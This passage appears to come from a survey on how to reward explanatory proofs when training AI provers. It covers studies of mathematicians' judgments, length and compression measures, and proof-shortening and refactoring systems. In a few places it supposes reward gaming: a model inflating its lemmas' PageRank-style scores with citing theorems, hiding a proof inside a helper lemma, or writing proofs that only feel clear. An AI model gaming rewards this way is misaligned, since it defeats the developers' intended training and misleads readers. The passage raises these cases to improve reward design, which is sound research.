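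Both pairs of philosophers still expect a good deal of agreement, because people's minds work in broadly similar ways. This reasoning is convincing for the limits of working memory but less so for background knowledge, which differs greatly between a first-year student and a specialist. Morris and Halpern therefore specify what the reader knows, and a reward based on readers would have to do the same.

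Readers can also feel that they understand something when they do not. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, like D'Alessandro and Lehet, answer that this feeling is not the same as understanding. This defends their definitions well, but it does not make readers' ratings reliable. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos think that people judge proofs by noticing their own gain in understanding, so a false sense of understanding would lead to an inaccurate rating. A model trained on such ratings might learn to write proofs that feel clear without enabling readers to do anything new. Testing what readers can do would make it harder for such proofs to score well.

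Testing people during training would be slow and expensive, so developers would probably want to use AI readers. Avigad's theory supports this most, because he wants to describe mathematical abilities without regard to whether a student, a neural network or a whole research community has them. But Inglis and Mejía-Ramos's account depends on human memory. A language model can refer back to every line of a proof that fits in its input, so it may not need the organization that a person does. It may also know the theorem from its training data. An AI reader could therefore be a good test of whether a proof contains useful ideas without reliably showing whether people can absorb them.

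If explanation lies in the proof, a program can try to score the text, for example by counting separate cases or replacing a constant with a variable. If it lies in the reader, someone has to test a reader and compare the result with what the same kind of reader can do unaided:

gain = score with the proof − score without the proof.

Suppose a student can answer one of the five questions unaided, two after reading Proof A and four after reading Proof B. The gains are 1 and 3, so the proofs no longer tie. For an expert who can answer all five unaided, both proofs would have a gain of 0.

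## What mathematicians say and judge when asked

Asking experts which of two proofs explains more would be much quicker than testing readers. Philosophers already rely on expert opinion, but often on one expert at a time. Hafner and Mancosu's objection to Steiner, for example, depends on what Pringsheim thought of his own proof. *As Thurston Says?* criticizes arguments that draw general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, and reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable.

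Experts must agree more closely about which proofs are explanatory if their judgments are used as a reward than if a proof is used as an example in philosophy. If experts ranked the same proofs in opposite orders, a model trained on one expert's rankings would learn that person's taste, and adding other experts' rankings would mostly add noise.

### The adjectives mathematicians choose

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed. The participants then rated how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. Inglis and Aberdein analysed the ratings with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together and treats each group as one underlying dimension. They found four dimensions on which proofs vary:

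- aesthetics (striking, ingenious, beautiful);
- intricacy (dense, difficult, not simple);
- utility (practical, informative, applicable);
- precision (careful, precise, rigorous).

The correlation between "beautiful" and "enlightening" was 0.57, but between "beautiful" and "simple" it was only 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Many mathematicians and philosophers have nonetheless thought that beautiful proofs are simple. Inglis and Aberdein suggest this is because simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first when someone asks for a beautiful one.

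"Explanatory" does not belong clearly to any of the four dimensions. Its loadings, which measure how strongly a word goes with each dimension, were 0.37 on precision, 0.31 on utility, −0.31 on intricacy and 0.10 on aesthetics. Together, the four dimensions account for about 34% of the variation in "explanatory" (the sum of its squared loadings), compared with 65% for "beautiful". The loadings for "explanatory" look more like those for "polished" than those for "enlightening", so some participants may have taken it to mean "well explained" rather than "showing why the theorem is true".

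Each participant rated a different proof from memory, so these results describe how mathematicians use words but can't show whether two mathematicians would describe the same proof the same way.

### One admired proof

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) gave 112 mathematicians the same proof and asked them to rate how well each of 20 adjectives described it. The theorem states that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof starts with a line through at least two of the points and a point off that line, chosen so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If this line contained three of the points, two of them would be on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point. The line from the chosen point to the farther of these two would then pass even closer to the nearer one, a contradiction.

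The proof appears in *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs, whose editors called it "simply the best". But 60% of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics, and 32% rated it above. Opinions also varied widely on intricacy, utility and precision, and neither research area nor career stage predicted a mathematician's opinions.

Inglis and Aberdein concluded that mathematicians do not share judgments of any quality that combines these four dimensions, and they counted explanatoriness as one such quality. Their evidence is too weak to include explanatoriness, because "explanatory" was not one of the 20 adjectives and the dimensions account for only about a third of its variation.

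Reputation also affects ratings. *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* (Sa, Alcock and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment in which Inglis and Aberdein told half of 203 mathematicians where the proof came from. Knowing the source raised the ratings of pure mathematicians but not those of applied mathematicians. Anyone collecting ratings of AI-written proofs should therefore probably hide who wrote them.

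### Comparing proofs instead of scoring them

Some of this disagreement could come from the rating scale. Suppose a strict judge scores four proofs 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a generous judge scores them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The judges differ on every score but agree on the order. A study of a single proof cannot distinguish this from a real disagreement. In training, the difference in strictness would disappear because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so both judges would produce advantages of −1, 0, 0 and +1.

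Differences in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement, though. In the single-proof study, 25 of the 112 mathematicians rated the proof high on utility but low on precision, while another 51 rated it high on both. These two groups seem to have disagreed about the proof's strengths.

*Comparative judgement* avoids rating scales altogether. Judges see two items at a time and choose the one with more of some quality, and a statistical model then finds the scores that best fit all their choices. In the usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, item i has a score βᵢ, and

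P(a judge prefers i to j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ)).

Only the gaps between scores matter. A gap of 0 means that judges are equally likely to choose either item, a gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, used this method with 16 mathematicians in Auckland and 22 at Rutgers. Each made 20 choices between proofs that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. The researchers asked them to choose the argument that best explains why the proposition holds, and not to focus on how a particular audience might receive it.

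| Proof | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges the equation and factorizes it, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Sets x = y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Checks 1 and 4, then shows that a third solution would imply 1 = 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ for any other x | 0.56 |
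| Two-column | Gives the Elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Finds the roots from a series expansion | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube into a box with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Uses a computer to find roots very near 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

To measure agreement, Mejía Ramos and colleagues repeatedly split the judges into two random halves, computed scores from each half and correlated them. The average correlation was 0.88 in Auckland and 0.95 for all 38 judges. Scores from Auckland and Rutgers correlated at 0.91, and scores from pure and applied mathematicians at 0.96.

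This agreement is impressive, but it probably overstates what a reward could rely on. The two lowest-scoring arguments may not be proofs, and a correlation across nine points can depend heavily on two extreme ones. A proof checker would reject at least the Experimental argument, so a reward given only to proofs that pass the checker would have to rank the higher-scoring arguments, whose scores are closer together. For example, the scores imply that judges would prefer the Elementary proof to the One-line proof only 57% of the time.

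The correlations also describe groups of judges rather than individuals. The Spearman–Brown formula, which relates reliability to the number of judges, implies that the scores of two individual Auckland mathematicians would correlate at only about 0.5. One person's ratings can also change over time. Sa and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15 mathematicians rated the beauty of 60 equations twice, two to three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61, though the second used a coarser scale.

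### What the judges were responding to

The Elementary and Two-column proofs use the same mathematical argument, but their scores imply that judges would prefer the Elementary one about 85% of the time. If judges had considered only the mathematical reasons, the two should have scored about the same. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the Two-column proof's extra detail hinders readers who already know algebra. Educational psychologists have similarly found that guidance that helps beginners hinders experts. The referees in First Proof also complained about AI-written solutions that spent too long on routine steps.

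The judges therefore seem to have imagined a reader like themselves, despite the instructions. That helps explain why they agreed, because mathematicians all know roughly the same things about polynomials. It also means that judges could agree much less on research-level proofs, where one may be a specialist and another may not. Mejía Ramos and colleagues predict the same and recommend testing it.

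The ranking also goes against how philosophers often classify proofs, with pictures as explanatory and proofs by contradiction as unexplanatory. Here the proof by contradiction scored far above the picture. One example of each kind is too few to refute these generalizations, but the result should discourage rewarding proofs by type. Lange might object that nothing about this equation is striking, so there is nothing to explain. If he is right, the judges may have agreed about the proofs' clarity rather than their explanatory quality.

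Agreement alone doesn't show that judges are answering the intended question. Johnson and Steinerberger (2017), in *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics*, asked people recruited online to rate how similar four short mathematical arguments were to four pieces of piano music. For 145 of 219 participants, the ratings correlated positively with the average of everyone else's, which is well above chance. A similar experiment with landscape paintings found slightly stronger agreement. People evidently agree to some extent on whether a proof resembles Schubert or Bach, but that agreement doesn't make their ratings a sensible reward for training a model.

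### Agreement about beauty

Sa and colleagues used comparative judgement to study beauty. They asked 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British undergraduates to choose the more beautiful of two equations, 20 times each. Scores from random halves of each group correlated at about 0.7. Scores from the British and Chinese mathematicians correlated at 0.85, and scores from the British mathematicians and the undergraduates at 0.78. All three groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first among the 20 equations.

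Part of this consensus was a preference for short equations. For British mathematicians, ten extra characters predicted a drop of 0.89 in an equation's score, nearly a quarter of the whole range. The effect was similar for the undergraduates, and in the same direction but not statistically significant for Chinese mathematicians. This is consistent with the near-zero correlation between "beautiful" and "simple", because the length of an equation is a very different measure from whether people call a whole proof simple.

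In a second study, 31 British mathematicians each made eight choices between proofs based on their beauty. There were eight proofs, five of them from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked first. The correlation between halves was 0.64, lower than the 0.88 for explanatory value in Auckland, but each judge made fewer choices and the eight proofs did not all prove the same theorem. So it is unclear whether mathematicians agree less about beauty or these comparisons were harder.

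Beauty would be a poor substitute for explanation. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) asked undergraduates to judge a proof's aesthetics and measured their understanding of it with a self-report and two tests. Students who reported understanding the proof better tended to find it more attractive, but their test results had almost no relationship with their aesthetic judgments.

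### Agreeing on proofs but not on reasons

In a doctoral thesis, Sa found that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which mathematical objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them beautiful. So even if mathematicians agree about which proofs are better, they could disagree about a written list of criteria for scoring them.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much lists of written criteria leave out. They trained one model to predict outcomes from the full text, and another to predict them only from scores on written criteria and automatic checks. The outcomes included votes on answers at a mathematics question-and-answer site and decisions about whether to merge contributions to Mathlib. The gap between the two models was 8% to 26% across the mathematical tasks, even after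 they allowed for the estimated value of criteria they had missed.

Most of the shared preference in mathematics can therefore be put into words, but some of it apparently can't. Votes and merges also depend on correctness, usefulness and fit with a library's needs, so the part that can't be put into words doesn't specifically measure explanatory quality.

### What mathematicians write unprompted

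Unlike the rating and comparison studies, which asked people for their opinions, published papers show what mathematicians say about explanation unprompted. Mejia-Ramos, Alcock and colleagues (2019), in *Using corpus linguistics to investigate mathematical explanation*, counted "explain" and related words in a large collection of research papers. Mathematicians used these words to describe their work about half as often as physicists did.

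In *Proof, explanation, and justification in mathematical practice*, Mizrahi searched five mathematics journals for articles containing "proof" together with a word for explaining, such as "explain" or "elucidate", or a word for justifying, such as "prove" or "show". Words for justifying were much more common, and Mizrahi suggests that proofs may do more to justify theorems than to explain them.

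This is weak evidence about what mathematicians value. Almost every proof contains "show" or "prove", whatever its author thinks about explanation. The search also counted an article as explanatory if both words appeared anywhere in it, even if it only explained its notation and proved a theorem ten pages later.

D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read 5,000 mathematics preprints and pick out passages where authors discussed why a result holds, however they phrased it. It flagged far too many at first, so D'Alessandro had it discard the weaker ones, which left about 1,250 passages from 735 papers. D'Alessandro estimates that 20% of these are unambiguous cases, 60% are arguable and 20% show little sign of concern with explanation. This suggests that about 3% of the preprints contain a clear case and about 12% contain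 at least an arguable one.

One author complained that an earlier proof was "too magical". Another avoided an advanced theory so that readers wouldn't have to learn it, but warned that the results would then seem "somewhat miraculous". In the second case, a better explanation would have required more work from the reader, and someone designing a reward would have to decide whether it justified the extra effort.

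The percentages are rough because they depend on one philosopher's estimate and, although D'Alessandro checked many of the quotations, nobody measured how many passages Gemini missed. The prompt also named symmetry, unity and simplicity as signs of explanation and included a long survey of philosophical theories. Gemini's later conclusion that theories based on unification fit the passages well may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

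D'Alessandro rejects the idea that low counts make explanation unimportant, since much of a normal paper is routine calculation and standard arguments. For the same reason, developers should not treat the other 97% of papers as examples of unexplanatory proofs. The roughly 250 clear passages would be more useful for testing whether a proposed reward gives higher scores to the proofs that their authors called explanatory.

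### What could serve as a target

The most promising target is mathematicians' ranking of several proofs of the same theorem by how well they explain it. Judges agree on this more than on the other qualities studied here, and like Wilhelm's comparisons, it suits GRPO. Close pairs should probably count as ties, because a 57% preference is not much better than chance. Judges also agree enough on beauty when they compare proofs, but beauty doesn't reliably go with understanding. Ratings of a single proof's aesthetics, utility or precision vary too much between judges, and none of these studies tested whether judges would agree more on utility or precision if they compared proofs.

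Researchers would first need to repeat the comparisons with harder theorems and with proofs that a checker has accepted. Even if mathematicians still agreed, they could not supply the reward directly, because training would require too many judgements. Mejía Ramos and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of ten judgements per item, or 40 for a group of four accepted proofs. At one group per problem, training on 10,000 problems would take 400,000 judgements, more than 500 times as many as their 38 mathematicians made. Each time the model returned to a problem, it would write new proofs that also needed judging.

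## Length, compression and reuse as computable measures

A program can count the tokens in a proof almost instantly, but a mathematician needs time to judge its quality. Some Lean users already *golf* formal proofs for fun, making them as short as possible whether or not they become clearer. Length is also easy to turn into a reward, since shorter accepted proofs can score higher. Whether such a reward would favour proofs that explain depends on what the program counts and what short proofs leave out.

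### Who pays for a lemma

Suppose a fact takes 40 tokens to prove and 5 to cite. An author can repeat the proof wherever they use the fact, or prove it once as a helper lemma and cite the lemma.

| Times needed | Tokens if written out each time | Tokens if proved once and cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 3 | 120 | 55 |

If the fact takes L tokens to prove and c tokens to cite, and m proofs need it, the lemma saves

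mL − (L + mc)

tokens. With L = 40 and c = 5, this is −5 for one use and 65 for three. A fact that takes only 6 tokens to prove would need at least seven uses before a lemma saved anything. The lemma's own statement adds some length too, which these figures ignore.

The totals in the table are simple examples of *description length*, the combined length of a set of shared definitions and everything written in terms of them. Minimizing it requires considering the whole library at once, but training usually scores one proof at a time. Suppose three problems each need the 40-token fact, and a model makes two accepted attempts at each problem, one with a helper lemma (45 tokens) and one without (40 tokens). If the reward is 1 − length/100, the attempts earn 0.55 and 0.60, so their advantages are −0.025 and +0.025. Training therefore favours writing the fact out on all three problems, which takes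 120 tokens in total instead of the 55 needed if the proofs shared one lemma.

If the lemma were already in the library, an attempt that cited it would need 5 tokens instead of 40, and its advantage would be +0.175. A reward for short proofs therefore encourages a model to use existing lemmas but not to contribute new ones. It could also make AI-written libraries rely more on inline claims, which *Lean Census* found are already common there.

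Leaving helper lemmas out of the count would be worse, because a model could move its entire proof into a lemma and keep a main proof of 5 tokens. A fairer reward would credit each lemma with the tokens it saves across the library, but those savings appear only after someone rewrites the other proofs to use it.

### Mathematics as compression

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue that compression distinguishes the mathematics people value from the much larger body of valid deductions. Their first example shows how a few well-chosen symbols shorten the way we write numbers. With only a symbol for one, 365 takes 365 symbols. If we add symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 3 + 6 + 5 = 14. With six different symbols, for 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, we can write any number below a million using at most 54 symbols in total.

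Most collections of strings don't compress like this. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 letters from a two-letter alphabet, and most of them contain no pattern worth naming. Aksenov and colleagues prove that a set of named patterns cannot shorten all strings by more than a fixed factor unless the set grows very fast with the length of the strings.

To see which case human mathematics resembles, they measured roughly 460,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems in Mathlib. The *wrapped length* of an item is the number of tokens its author wrote. Its *unwrapped length* is the number of basic symbols left after replacing every reference with its full definition or proof until no references remain. Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer of references and reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols for one result in algebraic geometry, while the median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at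 almost every depth. Mathlib therefore behaves more like the numbers than like the strings.

This is good evidence that layered definitions make advanced mathematics manageable, but much weaker evidence that compression makes mathematics valuable, because Aksenov and colleagues did not measure any library that people don't value. Any library, including one written by AI, might produce similar curves if its authors keep entries short and build on earlier ones.

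Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, applies the idea to single proofs. His 1980s doctoral thesis on automatic program understanding described a system that looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced them with library calls. He now suggests judging how comprehensible a proof is partly by its size relative to a shared library. If a proof mentions groups, the definition of a group doesn't count toward its size, because the library already contains it. Naming patterns that repeat within a proof can also shorten it, and an AI system that fails to do this makes its proofs longer and perhaps harder to follow. Letovsky argues that elegance, simplicity, symmetry and abstraction often come down to size too, in reply to the many people who think comprehensibility can't be that simple.

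Letovsky has a point about many cases. Symmetry lets one argument replace several, and abstraction lets one lemma replace many. But in the calculator example, Proof B explains much more than Proof A, and the two are about the same length. Proof A needs sixteen equations such as 123321 = 37 × 3333, which take 80 tokens if each number and symbol counts as one. For Proof B, the Lean proof of the general formula, shown earlier, takes 70 tokens, plus whatever it takes to apply the formula to the keypad. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria, and that comprehensibility and insight may need separate treatment.

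### Scores for theorems rather than proofs

Aksenov and colleagues also propose two scores that might help AI agents decide which mathematics to explore:

reductive compression = unwrapped length / wrapped length

deductive compression = wrapped length of the proof / wrapped length of the statement.

The first measure is high where definitions save a lot of writing. The second is high for theorems with short statements and long proofs, so it should be high for Fermat's Last Theorem.

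These scores are for choosing theorems and would work badly as rewards for choosing proofs. When the theorem is fixed, deductive compression rises with proof length, so the 1,097-token proof of the Putnam problem would score fourteen times as high as the 76-token one. Reductive compression is high for anything short that cites something deep. For example, one abbreviation in Mathlib is 7 tokens long and unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ symbols.

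The scores have problems even for theorems, because deductive compression can be arbitrarily large for statements that few mathematicians would find very interesting. One example is the statement that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. A few tokens can define an enormous k, but the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that the length of any proof of the statement must grow at least as fast as the square root of k.

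Aksenov and colleagues therefore suggest a refinement based on PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. It models a reader who usually moves from a theorem to one of the results it cites, but sometimes jumps to a random item in the library, with a preference for items that have high compression scores. An item's final score is the share of time the reader spends there. A helper lemma that many high-scoring theorems cite would get credit that the length of a single proof can't give it. A model could presumably raise the score of its own lemmas by writing more theorems that cite them, much as website owners once built pages to link to each other. Aksenov and colleagues have not yet compared any of these scores with human judgements.

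### Training a model to shorten proofs

ProofOptimizer, a 7-billion-parameter model from Gu and colleagues, shortens proofs. They counted the tokens in a proof but excluded comments and line breaks, so a model gained nothing by deleting or adding helpful comments.

Few examples exist of the same proof before and after simplification, so they generated their own. They started with problems that had solutions in ordinary language. A model turned each solution into a Lean outline that stated the main steps without proving them, and they made each step a separate theorem, for a total of 518,000. They discarded the theorems that a list of automatic tactics could prove, which left 307,000. An existing prover found proofs for 145,000 of these, and those became the proofs to shorten.

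The first training method was *expert iteration*. The model wrote four shorter versions of each proof, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. If the shortest valid version was at least 20% shorter than the original, the model trained on that pair. The shortened proofs were the starting points for the next round, and there were three rounds.

The second method was reinforcement learning after two rounds of expert iteration. If x is the original proof, y is the new one, and |x| and |y| are their lengths, the reward is

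R = (|x| − |y|) / |x| if y is valid and no longer than x, and R = 0 otherwise.

The paper prints the numerator as |y| − |x|, which would give every shorter proof a negative reward. This is almost certainly a misprint, because a model trained that way would have learned to leave proofs unchanged.

Suppose the original proof has 200 tokens and the model makes four attempts: a valid proof of 50 tokens, a valid proof of 100, an unchanged copy and an invalid proof. The rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about +0.44, +0.19, −0.31 and −0.31. Correct proofs no longer tie with each other, but the unchanged copy ties with the invalid proof. That is reasonable here because the original proof is still available if an attempt fails. A model that had to find its own proofs would need a separate reward for correctness.

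Gu and colleagues tested both methods on machine-written proofs of 194 problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly competition problems, and 75 harder ones from PutnamBench. They first ran a simple program that deletes tactics that have no effect. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

| | After deleting useless tactics | One attempt, expert iteration | One attempt, reinforcement learning | Best of 32, expert iteration | Best of 32, reinforcement learning |
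|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 302 | 241 | 190 | 153 | 152 |
| PutnamBench | 1,359 | 1,328 | 1,303 | 1,161 | 1,258 |

Reinforcement learning produced a better single attempt than expert iteration, but its attempts became too similar. On PutnamBench, the best of 32 attempts was 167 tokens shorter than a single attempt after expert iteration, but only 45 tokens shorter after reinforcement learning. This loss of diversity also matters for explanation, because a reward can reinforce an unusual and illuminating proof only if the model sometimes writes one.

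Gu and colleagues got the best results by repeatedly feeding the shortest proof so far back into the expert-iteration model. Six rounds of 64 attempts and two of 1,024 cut the average length from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F, and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench. Shortening Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs took about 3,000 hours on a high-end GPU per problem. In that experiment, they kept the statement of every helper lemma and shortened only the proofs, so the results don't show how much shorter the proofs would be with better lemmas.

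Shorter proofs also seem to be slightly better training material. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of their base model on machine-written proofs that averaged 147 tokens, and another on shortened versions that averaged 85. The second copy did about 2% better on miniF2F. This is a small gain on one benchmark, but it suggests that the shortening did not remove much that a model needs to learn. They did not test whether people found the shorter proofs easier to understand.

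### When the shortest proof is one command

The obvious objection is that the shortest proof may be a single automatic tactic that shows a reader nothing. Gu and colleagues report that many miniF2F proofs shrank to one step, typically a call to a tactic such as `linarith`, which settles linear equations and inequalities.

One miniF2F problem is to prove that a negative whole number x is at most −449 if 24x leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1199. The original proof tries every value from −448 to −1 and finds that none works. The shortened proof is one word, `omega`, which calls a procedure for linear arithmetic with whole numbers. It runs five times as fast, and a reader seems to have lost nothing, since the original was also brute force. A good explanation exists, but neither proof contains it. Since 24 × 50 = 1200 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1199, multiplying by 50 undoes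 multiplying by 24. So x must leave the same remainder as 15 × 50 = 750, and the largest negative number that does so is 750 − 1199 = −449. A Lean proof that followed this reasoning would need more than one token, so it would always be longer than `omega`.

In another case, shortening removed steps that a reader would probably want. The problem gives three equations:

3a + b + c = −3
a + 3b + c = 9
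a + b + 3c = 19

The task is to show that abc = −56. The original proof has 214 tokens, many of them unnecessary, but it subtracts the equations to get b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, then finds a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7. The 11-token version states that a = −4 and leaves everything else to automation. The best version for a reader is probably somewhere in between.

The calculator numbers are an even clearer example. Lean's `decide` completes Proof A in one token, while the general formula behind Proof B takes 70. `omega` should be able to prove the general theorem in one token too. A reader could still learn from the theorem's statement that even spacing is enough, but could no longer see from its proof where the 37 comes from.

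Measuring description length over the whole library wouldn't solve this problem. If ten theorems each have a one-token proof by `decide`, no lemma can shorten them. A powerful tactic is like a library entry that every proof can use but whose own length isn't counted, so description length has the same problem as Kitcher's account of unification.

A reward could instead penalize what a tactic does internally. Aksenov and colleagues considered counting the references in Lean's internal version of each proof, but found that simplification and rewriting tactics made some items look long without adding mathematical depth. They therefore counted each tactic call as one token, which is sensible for studying a library, but a reward using that count would barely penalize automation. Counting internal references wouldn't reliably penalize `decide` either, because the proof it generates leaves most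 of the calculation to the kernel.

Penalizing time works better against large searches. Gu and colleagues found that some shortened proofs were much slower than the originals. For example, one theorem states that if two positive whole numbers have greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112, their sum is at least 72. The original proof went through 71 values of the first number and quickly eliminated all but two before considering the second. The shortened proof tried all 5,041 pairs, which increased the time from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. When they minimized Lean's measure of computational work instead of length, no miniF2F proof became slower, and the average length was still only 96 tokens. But a time penalty would discourage brute force only when there is a lot of it, since `omega` was faster than the proof it replaced and sixteen small divisions take almost no time.

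### Rewarding other features

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried rewarding three other features of accepted proofs while training a 7-billion-parameter prover. Failed proofs got no bonus, as in other gated rewards.

- The *tactic count* is the number of steps in the proof.
- The *automation level* is the average power of the proof's tactics, according to a fixed table that gives high values to tactics such as `ring` and `linarith`.
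- *State change* is max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before), which measures how much of the remaining work a step completes. A step that finishes one of two goals scores 0.5, and a step that divides one goal into two easier ones scores 0.

With a pass-or-fail reward alone, the model proved 68.4% of the theorems in miniF2F's test set. Adding each bonus separately gave 69.2%, 68.0% and 67.2% respectively. The largest change from the pass-or-fail score was about three problems out of 244, and Ji and colleagues concluded that the bonuses brought no obvious improvement.

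The small gain from the tactic count is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues write that fewer tactics often mean a more elegant proof, but their printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs. Either the formula is wrong or the model was trained to do the opposite of what they intended. They also measured only how many theorems the model proved, so the bonuses could have made the proofs better or worse without affecting the results.

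A program can easily compute the automation bonus, but someone has to decide whether more automation is good. Ji and colleagues treat powerful tactics as a merit because one command can replace dozens of manual steps, whereas Gu and colleagues count needless automation as a fault. The state-change bonus has a similar problem, because dividing a goal into cases or intermediate claims often makes a proof understandable.

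### Reorganizing proofs around lemmas

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, reject length as the main target. They point out that people who formalize mathematics often get a proof to compile first and reorganize it afterwards. Golfing is a legitimate part of this work, but the central task is to find parts of the argument that deserve to be general lemmas. Their system, built on Claude Opus 4.6, does this in four phases:

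1. *Extraction.* The system selects meaningful fragments of the proof and turns each into a separate theorem.
2. *Helper design.* It groups similar fragments and designs cleaner, more general lemmas to replace them.
3. *Proving.* It proves the new lemmas, using the original fragments as a guide.
4. *Repair.* It rewrites the main proof to use the lemmas and deletes the temporary theorems.

A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, advises mainly on the first two phases, so the agent working with Lean doesn't have to handle error messages and mathematical design at once. When Fu and colleagues removed this advice, the system's output scored worse than the proofs it started with.

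They compared the system with Claude Code running an existing refactoring command, on 96 machine-written proofs of PutnamBench problems and 12 from the 2025 Putnam competition. A model judge scored each result from 1 to 5 on fifteen criteria and was told not to reward shorter proofs or more lemmas for their own sake. "Signature quality" in the table means how natural, economical and general the lemma statements are.

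| | Putnam 2025, baseline | Putnam 2025, Proof-Refactor | PutnamBench, baseline | PutnamBench, Proof-Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Signature quality | 3.76 | 4.28 | 3.46 | 4.14 |
| Tactic quality | 4.04 | 4.22 | 3.97 | 4.19 |
| Words removed from the file | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The average gains were 0.31 and 0.45 points, with the largest improvement in signature quality. Word counts did not track these scores. Proof-Refactor scored higher than the baseline on both sets, but it removed fewer words on the 2025 problems and more on the other set. A reward for short files would therefore have scored the baseline higher on the 2025 problems.

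How much the gains mean depends on how reliable the judge is. Human reviewers using the same criteria agreed with it about which version was better on 75% of 28 problems, where guessing would give 50%. The criteria also favour general, reusable lemmas, which the system was built to produce. Many proofs may also have got worse despite the average gains. In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.31 for the full system, but a win rate of 39.1% and a loss rate of 52.2%. These percentages would fit 9 wins and 12 losses among 23 problems. If so, the system worsened slightly more proofs than it improved, and a few large improvements raised the average.

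The best case is impressive, though. A problem from the 1968 Putnam competition concerns *compact* sets of rational numbers, in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. It asks for a proof that, for any list of compact sets K₀, K₁, K₂, …, some compact set doesn't fit inside any of them. For each n, one can choose a rational number qₙ outside Kₙ, so that these numbers converge to 0. Together with 0, they form a compact set that doesn't fit inside any Kₙ because it contains qₙ.

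Most of the original Lean proof's 86 lines show from first principles that the new set is compact. The baseline moved this argument almost unchanged into a helper lemma about these particular numbers, which left 84 lines. Proof-Refactor instead proved two general facts. One is that every non-empty open set of rationals contains a point outside any given compact set. The other is that a sequence converges to x if its nth term is always within 1/(n + 1) of x. These facts let it use Mathlib's existing theorem that a convergent sequence together with its limit is compact. The result has 52 lines, and the main proof follows the idea above much more closely.

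Here the clearer proof is also the shortest, as Letovsky would expect, and the saving came from finding the right connection to the library. But a good lemma doesn't always save space. Another Putnam problem asks for every polynomial P such that P(0) = 0 and P(x² + 1) = P(x)² + 1. Proof-Refactor introduced four helper lemmas and used each of them once, so they probably made the proof longer. One states that P leaves every number in the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 26, … unchanged, where each number is one more than the square of the previous one. The solution depends on this lemma, because a polynomial that agrees with x at infinitely many points must be x.

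The baseline kept this fact as an inline claim with a comment, which is just as informative to a reader as a separate lemma and avoids the overhead. A reward for short proofs would not penalise this. But if a stronger tactic could finish the proof without the claim, deleting it would earn a higher reward, and a reader would no longer see why P has to be x.

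## Model judges of proof quality, as evaluation and as reward

A token count doesn't show whether a deleted claim was padding or the proof's central idea. A language model might be able to distinguish the two, because it can follow the argument, and it costs far less than a mathematician. A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs, usually against a written list of criteria called a *rubric*. Fu and colleagues used one to score refactored proofs, and it agreed with human reviewers on about three quarters of the cases they checked. A judge used in training has to meet a higher standard, because the model being trained keeps changing its proofs to suit whatever the judge rewards.

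### Five measures of competition proofs

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) presents ProofRank, a benchmark in which a model must write complete proofs for 382 competition problems with known final answers. The benchmark has five measures, and on four of them some readers would prefer a low score.

| Measure | How it works | Who might prefer a low score |
|---|---|---|
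| Conciseness | A model shortens the proof as far as it can without changing the argument; the less it can cut, the more concise the proof | A beginner, or someone formalizing the proof |
| Computational ease | A judge picks which of two proofs relies less on calculation and case checking | Someone who wants a mechanical but complete argument |
| Cognitive simplicity | A judge picks which of two proofs is easier to follow | Someone looking for less standard ideas |
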